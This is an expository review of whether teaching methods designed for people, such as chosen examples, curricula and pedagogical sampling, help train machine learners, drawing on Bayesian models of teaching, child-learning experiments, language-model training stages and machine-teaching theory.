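# Whether teaching methods designed for people work for training machine learners

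## What a teacher relies on and how a machine learns

Teaching means deliberately choosing material to help someone learn what the teacher already knows. How well a choice works depends on how the learner interprets it. Suppose a teacher has a rectangle in mind on a blank board and may mark only two points inside it. A sensible teacher marks two opposite corners. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) found in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* that people who know a teacher placed the points tend to answer with the rectangle that fits between them. A learner that assumes the points are random can infer much less, because any larger rectangle that covers both is still possible.

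Engineers use many classroom methods to train machine learners. They pick clear examples, arrange material from easy to hard (a curriculum), set exercises and mark the answers, choose which texts a model will read (data selection), and write out explanations. With human pupils, these methods all rely on the pupil's habit of asking why the teacher did something. A pupil takes an odd example as a sign that its odd feature matters, and works out from a correction what the teacher wanted. A machine may not have this habit. It might use the structure that a teacher puts into the material, ignore it, or go wrong because of it. The effect could also differ between choosing examples and ordering lessons, and between kinds of learner.

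### Bayes' rule and the sampling assumption

The standard way to make the rectangle case exact is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of data. Write h for a hypothesis (here, a particular rectangle) and d for the data (the two marked points). Then

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) · P(h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers. P(h) is the prior, the learner's belief in h before seeing anything. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability that these data would have turned up if h were true. The belief afterwards is proportional to the product of the two, and the sum underneath only makes the beliefs add up to one.

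Computing the likelihood requires a sampling assumption, which is what a learner believes about how its examples were chosen. Shafto and colleagues describe three such assumptions. Under weak sampling, someone picks points without regard to the true rectangle, then correctly labels each one as inside or outside it. Under strong sampling, someone draws points at random from inside the rectangle. Under pedagogical sampling, a teacher chooses points to lead the learner to the rectangle.

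A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the board has 36 squares and the learner considers only two rectangles, equally likely beforehand. The small one has 6 squares, and the large one has 18, including those 6. The two marks fall on opposite corners of the small one.

| Sampling assumption | Likelihood if the small rectangle is right | Likelihood if the large rectangle is right | Belief in the small rectangle afterwards |
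|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/36 × 1/36 | 1/36 × 1/36 | 50% |
| Strong | 1/6 × 1/6 | 1/18 × 1/18 | 90% |
| Pedagogical, with a teacher who always marks opposite corners | 1/4 | 0 | 100% |

(The 1/4 comes from the rectangle having two diagonals and the teacher being able to start at either end.) The points, the labels and the prior are the same in every row. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) likewise builds two artificial learners with the same prior but different likelihoods. The first assumes weak sampling, and the second uses the probability that a helpful teacher would have shown these examples. A literal learner, like the first, takes examples at face value and infers nothing from why they were chosen. A pedagogic learner, like the second, assumes that a helpful teacher chose the examples and draws conclusions from that choice.

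The pedagogic learner has an advantage only if its assumption is true. If the two points fell at random inside the large rectangle, the learner in the bottom row ends up certain and wrong, while the one in the top row remains undecided. So it isn't obvious that an engineer should want a pedagogic learner, particularly when nobody has curated the data.

### How engineers train a network

Most current machine learners are neural networks. A network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, and training means adjusting them. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, gives the usual set-up. A loss function f puts a number on how wrong the network's output is for one example, and the engineer looks for parameters θ that make the average over all m training examples small:

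F(θ) = (1/m) Σ f(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as a picture, and yᵢ is the right answer for it. The search goes in steps. The gradient ∇F records how the average loss would change with a slight change in each parameter, and the training program moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) − α · ∇F(θ(old))

The number α is the step size, or learning rate. With large data sets, the program estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent. The order of the examples makes no difference to a learner that takes in the whole training set at once, but *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) counts stochastic gradient descent among the sequential learners, for which a teacher must also consider order.

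The theory behind the method usually assumes that the training examples and new cases are independent random draws from the same fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the average loss on the training set is a reasonable guide to the loss on new cases. A teacher who marks corners breaks this assumption on purpose, because corners are not typical points of a rectangle. The training program does not detect this and runs the same algorithm however the examples were chosen. Zhu and colleagues call the usual machine student "oblivious" to the possibility that someone constructed its training set specially.

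This is closely connected to Bayes' rule. A very common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Minimising the sum of this loss over the examples is the same as finding the parameters under which the right answers are most probable, so the loss is a likelihood in another form. (Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters, which acts as a prior.) Adding the logarithms for separate examples is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if the examples are independent draws. The loss function therefore contains an assumption about how the examples were sampled, though engineers mostly haven't thought of it as one. Shafto and colleagues remark that neural-network models of human learning specify how the weights change but generally not where the data come from.

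### The stages of training a language model

A language model is a network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Engineers train it in stages, using different material at each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for the Allen Institute for AI's models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, with a large collection of scientific papers. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens (less than two per cent of the pretraining total) rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers. The team chose material most deliberately at this stage, including some instructions and worked reasoning specifically to prepare the model for later stages. A third stage, of 50 or 100 billion tokens, trained the model to handle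 long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and everything after them took about nine.

Pretraining produces a base model, which treats an instruction as text to continue. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions. The later stages, called post-training, train it to answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sorts these stages by who or what does the judging. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers continue the training on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good response. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those comparisons, and its scores then guide the language model's training. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model from the comparisons without a reward model. In the last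 kind, a program does the judging, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests.

Training against a score in this way is reinforcement learning. Weissmann defines it as a process in which the learner interacts with an environment and finds, by trial and error, a strategy that earns a high total reward. The learner has no fixed set of right answers to copy. Pretraining resembles reading at school, fine-tuning resembles studying worked examples, and reinforcement learning resembles doing exercises and getting marks. These parallels describe what the engineers supply, but the network may not get from it what a pupil would.

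### Learning in the weights and learning in the prompt

All the learning described so far changes the parameters and is called in-weight learning. A language model can also learn from its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. A model shown four invented words with their plurals will often form the plural of a fifth correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) likens fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. A model's parameters are normally frozen while it is in use, so it can learn anything new only from the prompt. One exception is a research model by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that adjusts its own parameters, which Downes (2026) comments on in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*.

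A language model can learn quite different things from the same text depending on whether it reads the text in its prompt or is fine-tuned on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, some of whom appeared only with the name before the description. For those celebrities, they gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the description and tested whether it would pick the right name out of four. The model was nearly perfect when the whole data set was in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always preferred names that had followed a description in training. The researchers fixed this by having a model write out inferences from the material in context, including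 reversals, and adding them to the fine-tuning data.

Teaching through the prompt is not always better than fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues used both methods to teach 18 open models artificial languages, made of digit strings that obey a grammar. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on related languages. In-context learning did worse when the experimenters only swapped the symbols.

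Whether a network relies on its weights or its context depends partly on its training data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified learner with two predictors, one that has memorised answers and one that copies from the context. For each input, the learner uses whichever is likely to err less. Frequently repeated items favour memory, while a large stock of rare items, each predictable from its context, favours copying. As examples of the rare items accumulate during training, the memorised answers improve and in-context learning can fade. Fine-tuning a small Google language model to memorise certain facts also weakened its use of context. Finding that a teaching method doesn't help when a model learns through its weights is therefore little evidence about whether it would help in a prompt, and vice versa.

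### What a classifier leaves out and a language model could take in

Networks also differ in what engineers train them to predict, and for a teacher this may matter more than anything else about them. A classifier learns to give a label y for an input x. The full probability of a labelled example under a hypothesis h splits into two factors:

P(x, y | h) = P(x | h) · P(y | x, h)

The first factor is the probability that this input would appear at all, and the second is the probability of its label given the input. A classifier's loss contains only the second. Under weak sampling, leaving out the first factor makes no difference, because it is the same for every hypothesis and cancels out of Bayes' rule. When a teacher chose the inputs, the first factor contains the teacher's hint, so the loss misses it. In the rectangle case, both rectangles label the two marked points correctly, so both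 get a perfect score.

A classifier can still be taught. Different inputs produce different parameters, and a teacher who knows the algorithm can use this to build an effective teaching set. But the algorithm doesn't use the fact that someone chose these inputs over others.

Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, compared two kinds of learner on a made-up language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in the first order, correctly, and 6 times in the third, marked as an error. It never appeared in the second. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, accepted the verb in the second order because the verb was mostly correct elsewhere and the order was mostly correct with other verbs. A Bayesian model that treated the correct sentences as samples from the language rejected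 it, because an allowed order should have appeared at least once in 18 correct uses of the verb. Human learners given the same sentences accepted or rejected it depending on whether the experimenters presented the sentences as a speaker's talk or as items to judge right or wrong. Hsu and Griffiths add that the Bayesian model's extra inference makes it fragile, because it goes wrong if the sentences came from a process other than the one it assumes.

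A language model resembles the second learner. Its pretraining loss is the average of −log P(token | all earlier tokens) over every token in the text, with no division into inputs and labels. If a textbook page states a rule and then gives three examples, the model has to predict the examples as well as the rule, and it will predict them better if it has learned what sort of examples authors give for such a rule. That regularity is P(x | h), the factor missing from the classifier's loss. A model that had it in its weights could in principle use it to infer a rule from examples in a prompt, based on the fact that a teacher chose them.

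Later stages of training mostly drop this part of the task. Fine-tuning on instructions conventionally gives the request's tokens a weight of zero in the loss and the response's tokens a weight of one, according to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). That paper proposes weights in between, on the ground that a model trained without any signal from requests may struggle with unfamiliar ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends zero for the request, on the ground that loss on it wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. With that weighting, a language model in fine-tuning, like a classifier, learns what to answer but nothing directly about why someone asked this and not something else. Reinforcement learning is similar, since the reward depends on what the model writes.

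Whatever a language model knows about how teachers choose examples probably comes mainly from pretraining, where lessons are mixed with news stories, shopping pages and arguments between strangers. Most of that text was not written to teach a rule. To benefit from a teacher's choices, a model would have to recognise from the surrounding words that it is reading a lesson, and minimising the loss encourages this only as far as it improves the next prediction. A model could therefore learn to do this, but only experiments on trained models can show whether it does.

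## How people learn from examples a teacher has chosen

For nearly two decades, psychologists have tested whether people infer anything from a teacher's choice of examples. Mostly people do, although later studies have often found smaller or less robust effects than early ones. The research also produced an exact model of what a learner must work out to make these inferences, and therefore of what a machine would need to benefit from a teacher in the same way.

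### Three ways to pick an example

The three sampling assumptions differ in what determines an example's probability. Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker who teaches the word "cat" in a room of n objects. Under weak sampling, each object has probability 1/n whatever the word means, so an example only rules out meanings that contradict its label. Under strong sampling, if a possible meaning h covers |h| of the objects, each of those has probability 1/|h|, and m independent examples together have probability (1/|h|)^m. Each example that fits both a narrow and a broad meaning therefore makes the narrow one more probable relative to the broad one.

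In pedagogical sampling, the probability that a teacher chooses an example depends on both the true meaning of a word and the other meanings the learner might have in mind. A cat picked at random is rarely hairless, but a hairless cat is a good example for a learner who might think "cat" means anything with fur.

### A teacher and a learner who reason about each other

Shafto and colleagues turn pedagogical sampling into two equations. Write T(d | h) for the probability that a teacher with concept h in mind shows the examples d, and L(h | d) for the learner's belief in h after seeing them. Then

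T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) = T(d | h) · P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) · P(h′)

In the teacher's equation, the teacher is more likely to show an example the more it would raise the learner's belief in the right concept. The equation uses the sign ∝, meaning "in proportion to", because the probabilities of all the examples the teacher could show must add up to one. The learner's equation is Bayes' rule, with the probability that the teacher would choose the example as the likelihood.

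The exponent α controls how strict the teacher is. When α is very large, the teacher shows only the best examples. When α is zero, every true example is equally likely, so random sampling is a special case of the model. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, and argue that a less strict teacher does better when it has misjudged what the learner believes.

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. To solve them, one starts with a guess about how the teacher picks examples, works out what a learner would conclude, then works out what a teacher would show that learner, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing, which mathematicians call a fixed point. The model describes only the result of the reasoning, so people need not go through these steps in their heads.

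In a small example of this process, concept H1 contains only item a, and concept H2 contains a and b. The two are equally likely beforehand, α is 1, and the learner sees a as a positive example.

| Learner's assumption | Probability of a under H1 | Probability of a under H2 | Belief in H1 after seeing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strong sampling | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Teacher, one round | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
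| Teacher, two rounds | 1 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| Teacher, three rounds | 1 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

A learner who assumes strong sampling assigns H2 a probability of 1/3 after seeing a, and is certain of H2 after seeing b, because H1 doesn't contain b. A teacher of H2 chooses between a and b in the ratio 1/3 to 1, and so shows a with probability 1/4. A learner who knows this and sees a assigns H1 a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5. Further rounds of this reasoning bring the learner as close to certainty about H1 as one likes. The absence of b is evidence for H1 because a teacher of H2 could have shown b to rule out H1.

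What a learner infers from example a depends on what else the teacher could have shown. If the teacher may also give negative examples, and the reasoning starts from weak sampling, a teacher of H1 can identify it by showing b and saying that b is outside the concept. A teacher of either concept is then twice as likely to show b as a, so a learner who sees a still gives H1 a probability of 1/2, however many rounds of reasoning follow.

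The starting guess matters too, because the equations can have several solutions. If both concepts contained both items, a teacher could use item a to stand for H1 and item b for H2, or the other way round, and either code would work if the learner knew it. If the learner starts out assuming that a teacher of H1 shows item a 60 per cent of the time and a teacher of H2 shows it 40 per cent of the time, the calculation leaves those figures unchanged. It also leaves them unchanged if both start at 50 per cent, in which case the learner gains nothing from the examples. Shafto and colleagues therefore set the starting guess by rule, using weak sampling where negative examples are possible and strong sampling where they are not. The model also requires teacher and learner to start from the same guess, which is a strong requirement for two strangers, or for a person and a machine.

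### Rectangles, lines and switches

To test the model, Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play the rectangle game, none of them with a real partner. One group of 18 taught first and learned afterwards. Another 26 only learned, from points they believed a teacher had picked. The remaining 29 picked two points themselves and found out whether each lay inside the rectangle.

The students who taught behaved much as the model predicts. After adjusting for area, 87% of their positive examples fell in the corners of the rectangle, and 97% of their negative examples fell in the band just outside its edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the examples drew rectangles that put two positive examples in the corners and negative examples close to the boundary. Learners who had picked their own points did neither. When one example was positive and the other negative, only the students who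 had already taught put the positive example in a corner, while the other learners who believed they had a teacher did the opposite.

This comparison has a weakness, because the students who picked their own points saw different points from everyone else. An experiment with lines of varying length avoids the problem. Twenty-eight students each chose three lines to teach the range of lengths. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long one, whereas random draws would mostly give three medium ones. The experimenters then showed 84 other people three lines, either from these teachers or drawn at random, and independently varied what they told people about where the lines came from. People who were told that a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of new lengths, whether or not it was true. Strong sampling can't explain this, since the lines came from the true category under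 both descriptions. People who saw random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them gave the narrowest answers, so the belief can make learners generalize too narrowly when it is false.

In the last of these experiments, 86 students taught or learned how three switches affected one another, with two demonstrations per lesson. The teachers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at .94 or higher for each of the three causal patterns. Some demonstrations were ambiguous. If turning on the same switch twice lights up all three both times, that switch may activate the other two directly, or it may activate one, which then activates the other in a chain. A teacher who wanted to show a chain would have tried the middle switch too. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the demonstrations leaned further towards direct causes than the control group did, although the control group also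 leaned that way in one of the two ambiguous cases.

When chance had altered the demonstrations, however, only learners who had taught beforehand drew the predicted conclusions. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these learners remembered what they had chosen as teachers, so they did not have to work it out again. If so, the full inference is difficult even for adults, and many make only part of it without practice.

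### Words and who points at them

A child who hears one Dalmatian called a "fep" can't tell whether the word means Dalmatian, dog or animal. After several Dalmatians in a row, "dog" becomes less plausible. If one dog in ten were a Dalmatian, three dogs picked at random would all be Dalmatians only once in a thousand times. The psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum called this a "suspicious coincidence" (quoted in Spencer, Perone and colleagues, *Learning Words in Space and Time*, 2011). Xu and Tenenbaum found that both children and adults interpreted a new word more narrowly after three such examples than after one.

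Spencer and colleagues offered an explanation that involves no reasoning about samples. They proposed that people compare objects that appear side by side, which makes the objects' shared details easier to remember. When they showed the examples one at a time, the effect disappeared and tended to reverse. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 people each to find out why. Whether the examples appeared together or one at a time made no reliable difference, but the order of the trials did. The effect was large, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, in the six experiments where people saw single examples first. It was close to zero or slightly negative in the six where they saw sets of three first, apparently because they still had the earlier examples in mind when they saw a single one. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether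 sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, also found the original effect with both kinds of timing.

Strong sampling is enough to explain these results, without a helpful teacher. Xu and Tenenbaum also varied who chose the examples. In one condition, a teacher pointed out three objects of the same narrow kind. In the other, the teacher pointed out one, and the learner picked two more of that kind and was told they were right. The learner had the same three labelled objects in both conditions, but interpreted the word more narrowly when the teacher had chosen them all.

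The evidence for this result is weaker. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank (2016) estimated the original effect, found in 14 adults, at 1.49 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from almost zero to nearly 3. Their first attempt to replicate it, online with 195 people after exclusions, found an effect of 0.17, which was not statistically reliable. Across five attempts they found the effect, but it was smaller than in the original. The teacher in the first online version was only a few lines of text, and they suspected that people had not really believed there was one. This matters because a learner can get extra information from the choice of examples only if it believes they were chosen to teach it.

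### What children conclude from what a teacher leaves out

*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested whether children draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In its first experiment, 85 children aged four and five played with a toy made of plastic pipes that had four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a music pad and a mirror. A helpful teacher who knew all four would show all four, so a child who sees a teacher show only the squeaker has reason to think there is nothing else to find. The experimenter demonstrated the squeaker in different ways, or not at all, and then left the child to play.

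| What the experimenter did | Seconds of play | Different actions tried | Other functions found (out of 3) | Share of play on the squeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeaker | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Taught it, then broke off to do something else | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 | 53% |
| Set it off as if by accident | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 | 38% |
| Showed the toy without the squeaker | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 | not measured |

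Children who had a complete lesson explored less than the others. The most useful comparison is with children whose lesson was interrupted, because they saw the same demonstration, with the same words and eye contact, but knew the teacher might have had more to show.

In a follow-up with 64 children, some watched the lesson from a couple of metres away. Those who saw the experimenter teach another child found few of the other functions, 0.75 on average compared with 0.50 for children taught directly. Those who saw her teach a parent found an average of 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that children can apply a lesson for another child to themselves because they know roughly the same things, while an adult might need to hear something different. They admit that the watchers may have paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent.

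The children who saw the experimenter squeak the toy for her own pleasure also kept exploring, and found an average of 1.00 of the other functions. *Learning from others* (Shafto, Goodman and Frank, 2012) explains that someone who likes squeaking has no reason to press anything else, so children can't learn about the rest of the toy from her behaviour. In other situations, an observer can learn from someone pursuing a private goal. Suppose Bob knows how a box works and presses two buttons at once to turn on a light. If either button alone were enough, he could have pressed just that one. Assuming that he picks evenly among the presses that work, an observer's belief that the light needs both buttons rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It rises further if he is teaching, because a teacher would avoid a demonstration that left the learner confused.

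All the children who stopped looking wrongly assumed the toy did nothing else, when the experimenter had deliberately held back three functions. A literal learner, who took the squeak to show only that the toy squeaks, would have had no reason to stop. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that direct teaching is worthwhile when the teacher knows the subject well and has time to show everything that matters. Otherwise, the pupil may do better to explore first.

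In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with American two-year-olds. The children spent 66 per cent of their play on the function they had been taught, compared with 48 per cent after an interrupted lesson. The researchers then compared American children with children from Yucatec Mayan villages, where adults rarely teach small children explicitly. Both groups tried fewer actions after a lesson than after watching an adult use the toy absent-mindedly during a phone call, so schooling is evidently not necessary for the effect. Experience with teaching may still strengthen it, since among the Mayan children who had a lesson, the older half spent 85 per cent of their play on the demonstrated function and the younger half 49 per cent.

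A child who stops exploring may believe that the toy does nothing else, or that the teacher has shown the proper way to play with it. Shneidman and colleagues leave both explanations open for toddlers, but for older children they cite work by Gweon and others that favours the first. Four-year-olds rated a teacher lower if she had shown only one of a toy's four functions, and they explored more widely when she demonstrated the next toy. Children can therefore learn that a particular teacher leaves things out, much as a learner in the model could estimate a teacher's α from experience.

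Teaching does not always make children explore less, according to Zsoldos and Király (2025) in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*. They gave 148 preschoolers a toy with four functions. Some children saw an adult demonstrate one function. Others found one themselves, and the adult then either praised them or added that this was how one could play with the toy. Children given a demonstration and a lesson tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with 6.2 when the adult demonstrated and then broke off. Children who found a function themselves tried 5.8 with the teaching remark and 6.1 without it, and neither figure differed reliably from that of children left alone with the toy.

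The study confirms the original finding only in part. Children played equally long in every condition, and the difference in how many functions they found did not reach the statistical threshold that Zsoldos and Király had set. Their case that discovery protects exploration is also weaker than the title suggests. When they sorted the results by type of instruction and type of discovery, the teaching remark alone was enough to explain the number of actions. They also replaced ten children in the discovery groups who failed to find a function, twice as many as they replaced for passivity in the demonstration groups, so the children who remained in the discovery groups may have been keener explorers.

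A teacher can also tell learners explicitly how to interpret a demonstration. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes an experiment in which children copied unnecessary steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing that one particular person always does it that way.

### How early it starts, and what the cues do

Infants show some sensitivity to how people pick things in their first year or so. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Denison in which infants watched someone draw balls from a box. An unlikely draw surprised the infants if the person was blindfolded, but much less if the person could see and might have had a favourite.

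The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue that infants respond specifically to teaching, which they recognize by cues such as eye contact and the sound of their own name. Their best-known evidence is an experiment by Topál and colleagues with ten-month-olds. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A, then hides it under container B in full view, and many infants still search under A. They make this mistake much less often when the adult hides the toy without making eye contact or calling their name. Csibra and Gergely think the cues lead infants to expect a general lesson, such as that container A is the place for toys.

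Shafto and colleagues place this effect in the prior, meaning that the infant expects a certain kind of concept before seeing any example. But in the equations of their own model, the effect is in the likelihood, where the learner considers why the teacher chose this example over another. A learner could have either mechanism without the other, and the container experiment gives no direct evidence that infants think about the examples a teacher might have shown.

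By preschool age, the cues alone do not determine how much children explore. Bonawitz and colleagues found that children kept exploring when the adult had used all the usual cues but then broke off, and explored less after overhearing a lesson not addressed to them. The cues also may not work everywhere. Shneidman and colleagues cite earlier research in which they affected how much American infants imitated an adult, but not how much Yucatec Mayan infants did.

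### What teacher and learner must share

Even among adults, the model does not capture everything human teachers do. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of coloured beads by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all three. The model favours necklaces that fit few other sets of patterns. For one target set, with 0 and 1 standing for the two colours, the necklace 0000000111 also fits 13 wrong sets, while 0001100011 fits 46. Human teachers also preferred simple necklaces like the first.

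In a second experiment, 295 people tried to recover the patterns. They did better with the model's necklaces than with random ones that contained the right patterns, and better still with necklaces made by people. Ham and colleagues suspect that human teachers count on habits the model lacks, such as reading from left to right. Adding that habit to the model best explained the teachers' choices, while the habit without any reasoning about the learner explained them less well.

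A teacher who means to help may still fail if the learner doesn't share the teacher's assumptions. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes a study by Rosie Aboody and colleagues in which 20 people chose examples to teach a rule to 200 others, and only about half of the learners got it. When the model was given at most 55 possible rules, it inferred the right one from 75 per cent of the teachers' sets of examples. With 95 possible rules, it managed 55 per cent, close to the human result. Aboody and colleagues concluded that the learners were probably considering rules that their teachers hadn't thought of and that the examples therefore didn't exclude.

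## The best examples depend on the learner

Human teachers have to guess which rules their pupils are considering. A teacher of a machine can often find out, because anyone with the learning algorithm's code can run it on a training set and see the result. Machine teaching is the study of how to use this knowledge to construct the best training set for a known learner and a known target.

### Learning in reverse

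Ordinary machine learning starts with a training set and produces a model. Machine teaching starts with the desired model and looks for a training set that will produce it. Zhu and colleagues state the problem in two lines:

choose D to minimise Risk(θ̂) + η · Cost(D)

where θ̂ = A(D)

Here D is the training set, A is the learning algorithm, and θ̂ is the model that A produces from D. The risk measures how far this model is from the target θ*, for instance by the squared distance between their parameters. The cost is usually the number of examples, and η sets the weight of cost relative to accuracy. The second line is itself a learning problem, so the teacher has to work out which model the learner would produce from each candidate set. Even simple versions are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

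Choosing examples is useful even when the teacher already knows the target, because the teacher may have no direct way to transfer it. A geologist who can tell rock types apart can't copy that knowledge into a student's head, and has to teach it by choosing rocks to show the student. Someone who knows which details to extract from a web page may be unable to write that knowledge down as parameters. The same mathematics applies to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples, such as emails designed to shift the threshold of a spam filter.

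### Two examples instead of a thousand

The standard example is learning a threshold on a line from 0 to 1. Points at or above the threshold are positive and points below it are negative. The learner must find the threshold to within 0.001, and it always picks a threshold that agrees with every label it has seen.

If the examples are random, the average gap between neighbouring points is 1/n after n examples, so the learner needs about 1,000 for an error of a thousandth. In active learning, the learner chooses which points to have labelled. It can halve the remaining interval each time by choosing the midpoint, so about 10 questions are enough. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. Two would still be enough for an error of a millionth if the teacher placed them closer together.

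The usual measure of how many examples a teacher needs is the teaching dimension, which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. A set of examples teaches a concept if no other concept in the class agrees with all of them. The teaching dimension of a concept is the size of the smallest such set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest value among its concepts. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. To teach that the numbers from 9 up are positive, a teacher shows 8 as negative and 9 as positive. To teach that none of the numbers is positive, the teacher only has to show 10 as negative. The class has teaching dimension 2 because no threshold needs more than two examples.

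A literal learner can need many examples to learn a simple concept. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes a class that contains the concept "nothing is positive" and, for each input, the concept "only this input is positive". With 100 inputs, a teacher has to show all 100 as negative to teach "nothing is positive". A learner that expected the teacher to show the positive input whenever there was one would need only one negative example.

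A teacher and learner could turn such expectations into a private code. If they numbered all the concepts and inputs beforehand, the teacher could convey the seventeenth concept by showing the seventeenth input, and one example would always be enough. Theorists generally want to exclude such codes, and one common rule is that the learner must still get the concept right if someone adds more correct examples to the teacher's set. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to learners that must produce new valid strings of a language.

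Liu and Li (2026) prove in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* that, for any class of finite functions, the best code-free scheme needs no more examples than the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it is a standard guide to how many random examples a learner needs.

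### Same target, different learner

Most learners that engineers use pick one concept that fits the examples instead of keeping a list of all that fit, so the best examples depend on how the learner picks. A support vector machine, for instance, is a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. In the earlier threshold problem, the simplest form of this classifier places the threshold halfway between one negative and one positive example. The teacher can therefore use two examples far from the true threshold, as long as they are equally far from it.

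Regression shows the same dependence in numbers. Suppose a learner fits a line y = θx and the target slope is 1. Ordinary least squares picks the slope with the smallest squared error, so the single example x = 1, y = 1 teaches it perfectly. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength λ on large slopes, and from one example it learns

θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

With λ = 1, the same example gives a slope of only 1/2. To teach a slope of 1, the teacher has to show x = 1 with y = 2, a point above the true line, so that the penalty reduces the slope from 2 to 1.

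Liu and Zhu worked out the smallest teaching sets for ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression. The table shows what their formulas give for a target parameter of 1, with one input feature and no offset term.

| Learner | Smallest teaching set if λ = 1 | Smallest teaching set if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | x = 1 with y = 2 | x = 1 with y = 3 |
| Support vector machine | One positive example at x = 1 | Two identical positive examples at x = 1 |
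| Logistic regression | Four identical positive examples at x ≈ 0.81 | Eight identical positive examples at x ≈ 0.81 |

Few human teachers would think of any of these sets. The one for ridge regression contains a false answer. The two classifiers need copies of the same example because each copy can offset only a limited amount of the penalty. In general, the support vector machine needs λ‖θ*‖² copies, rounded up, where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the target parameter vector. Logistic regression needs about 3.6 times as many. The sets are odd partly because the teacher is aiming for the exact parameter. If the teacher only wants the right classifications, one example is enough for either classifier, since every positive value of θ gives the same decisions.

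A small mistake about the learner can spoil a perfect teaching set. Zhu and colleagues consider a teacher who prepares the ridge example for λ = 1 (x = 1, y = 2) but gives it to a learner with λ = 2. The learner gets a slope of (1 × 2)/(1 + 2), or 2/3, instead of 1. Ordinary least squares would get 2 from the same example. The learner with λ = 2 could correct for the mistake by changing y to 3 before learning, if it were given the λ that the teacher had assumed.

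The teacher may also not know which feature the learner uses. In an example from Dasgupta and colleagues, the positive inputs are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the negative inputs are the same points with minus signs. The learner places a threshold on one feature. If it uses the first, the best pair is (1, 2, 3) and its negative, because they are closest to zero on that feature. If it uses the second, the best pair is (2, 1, 3) and its negative. A teacher who doesn't know which feature the learner uses, and can't find out, has to show all six inputs. Without (1, 2, 3), for example, a learner that used the first feature could set its threshold at 1.5 and get that input wrong.

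Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher in this position must, in general, label every possible input. A teacher who can quiz the learner between examples needs far fewer examples, and their number exceeds the minimum only by a factor that grows with the logarithms of the numbers of inputs and concepts. The method requires a great many quiz questions, so it suits machines better than people.

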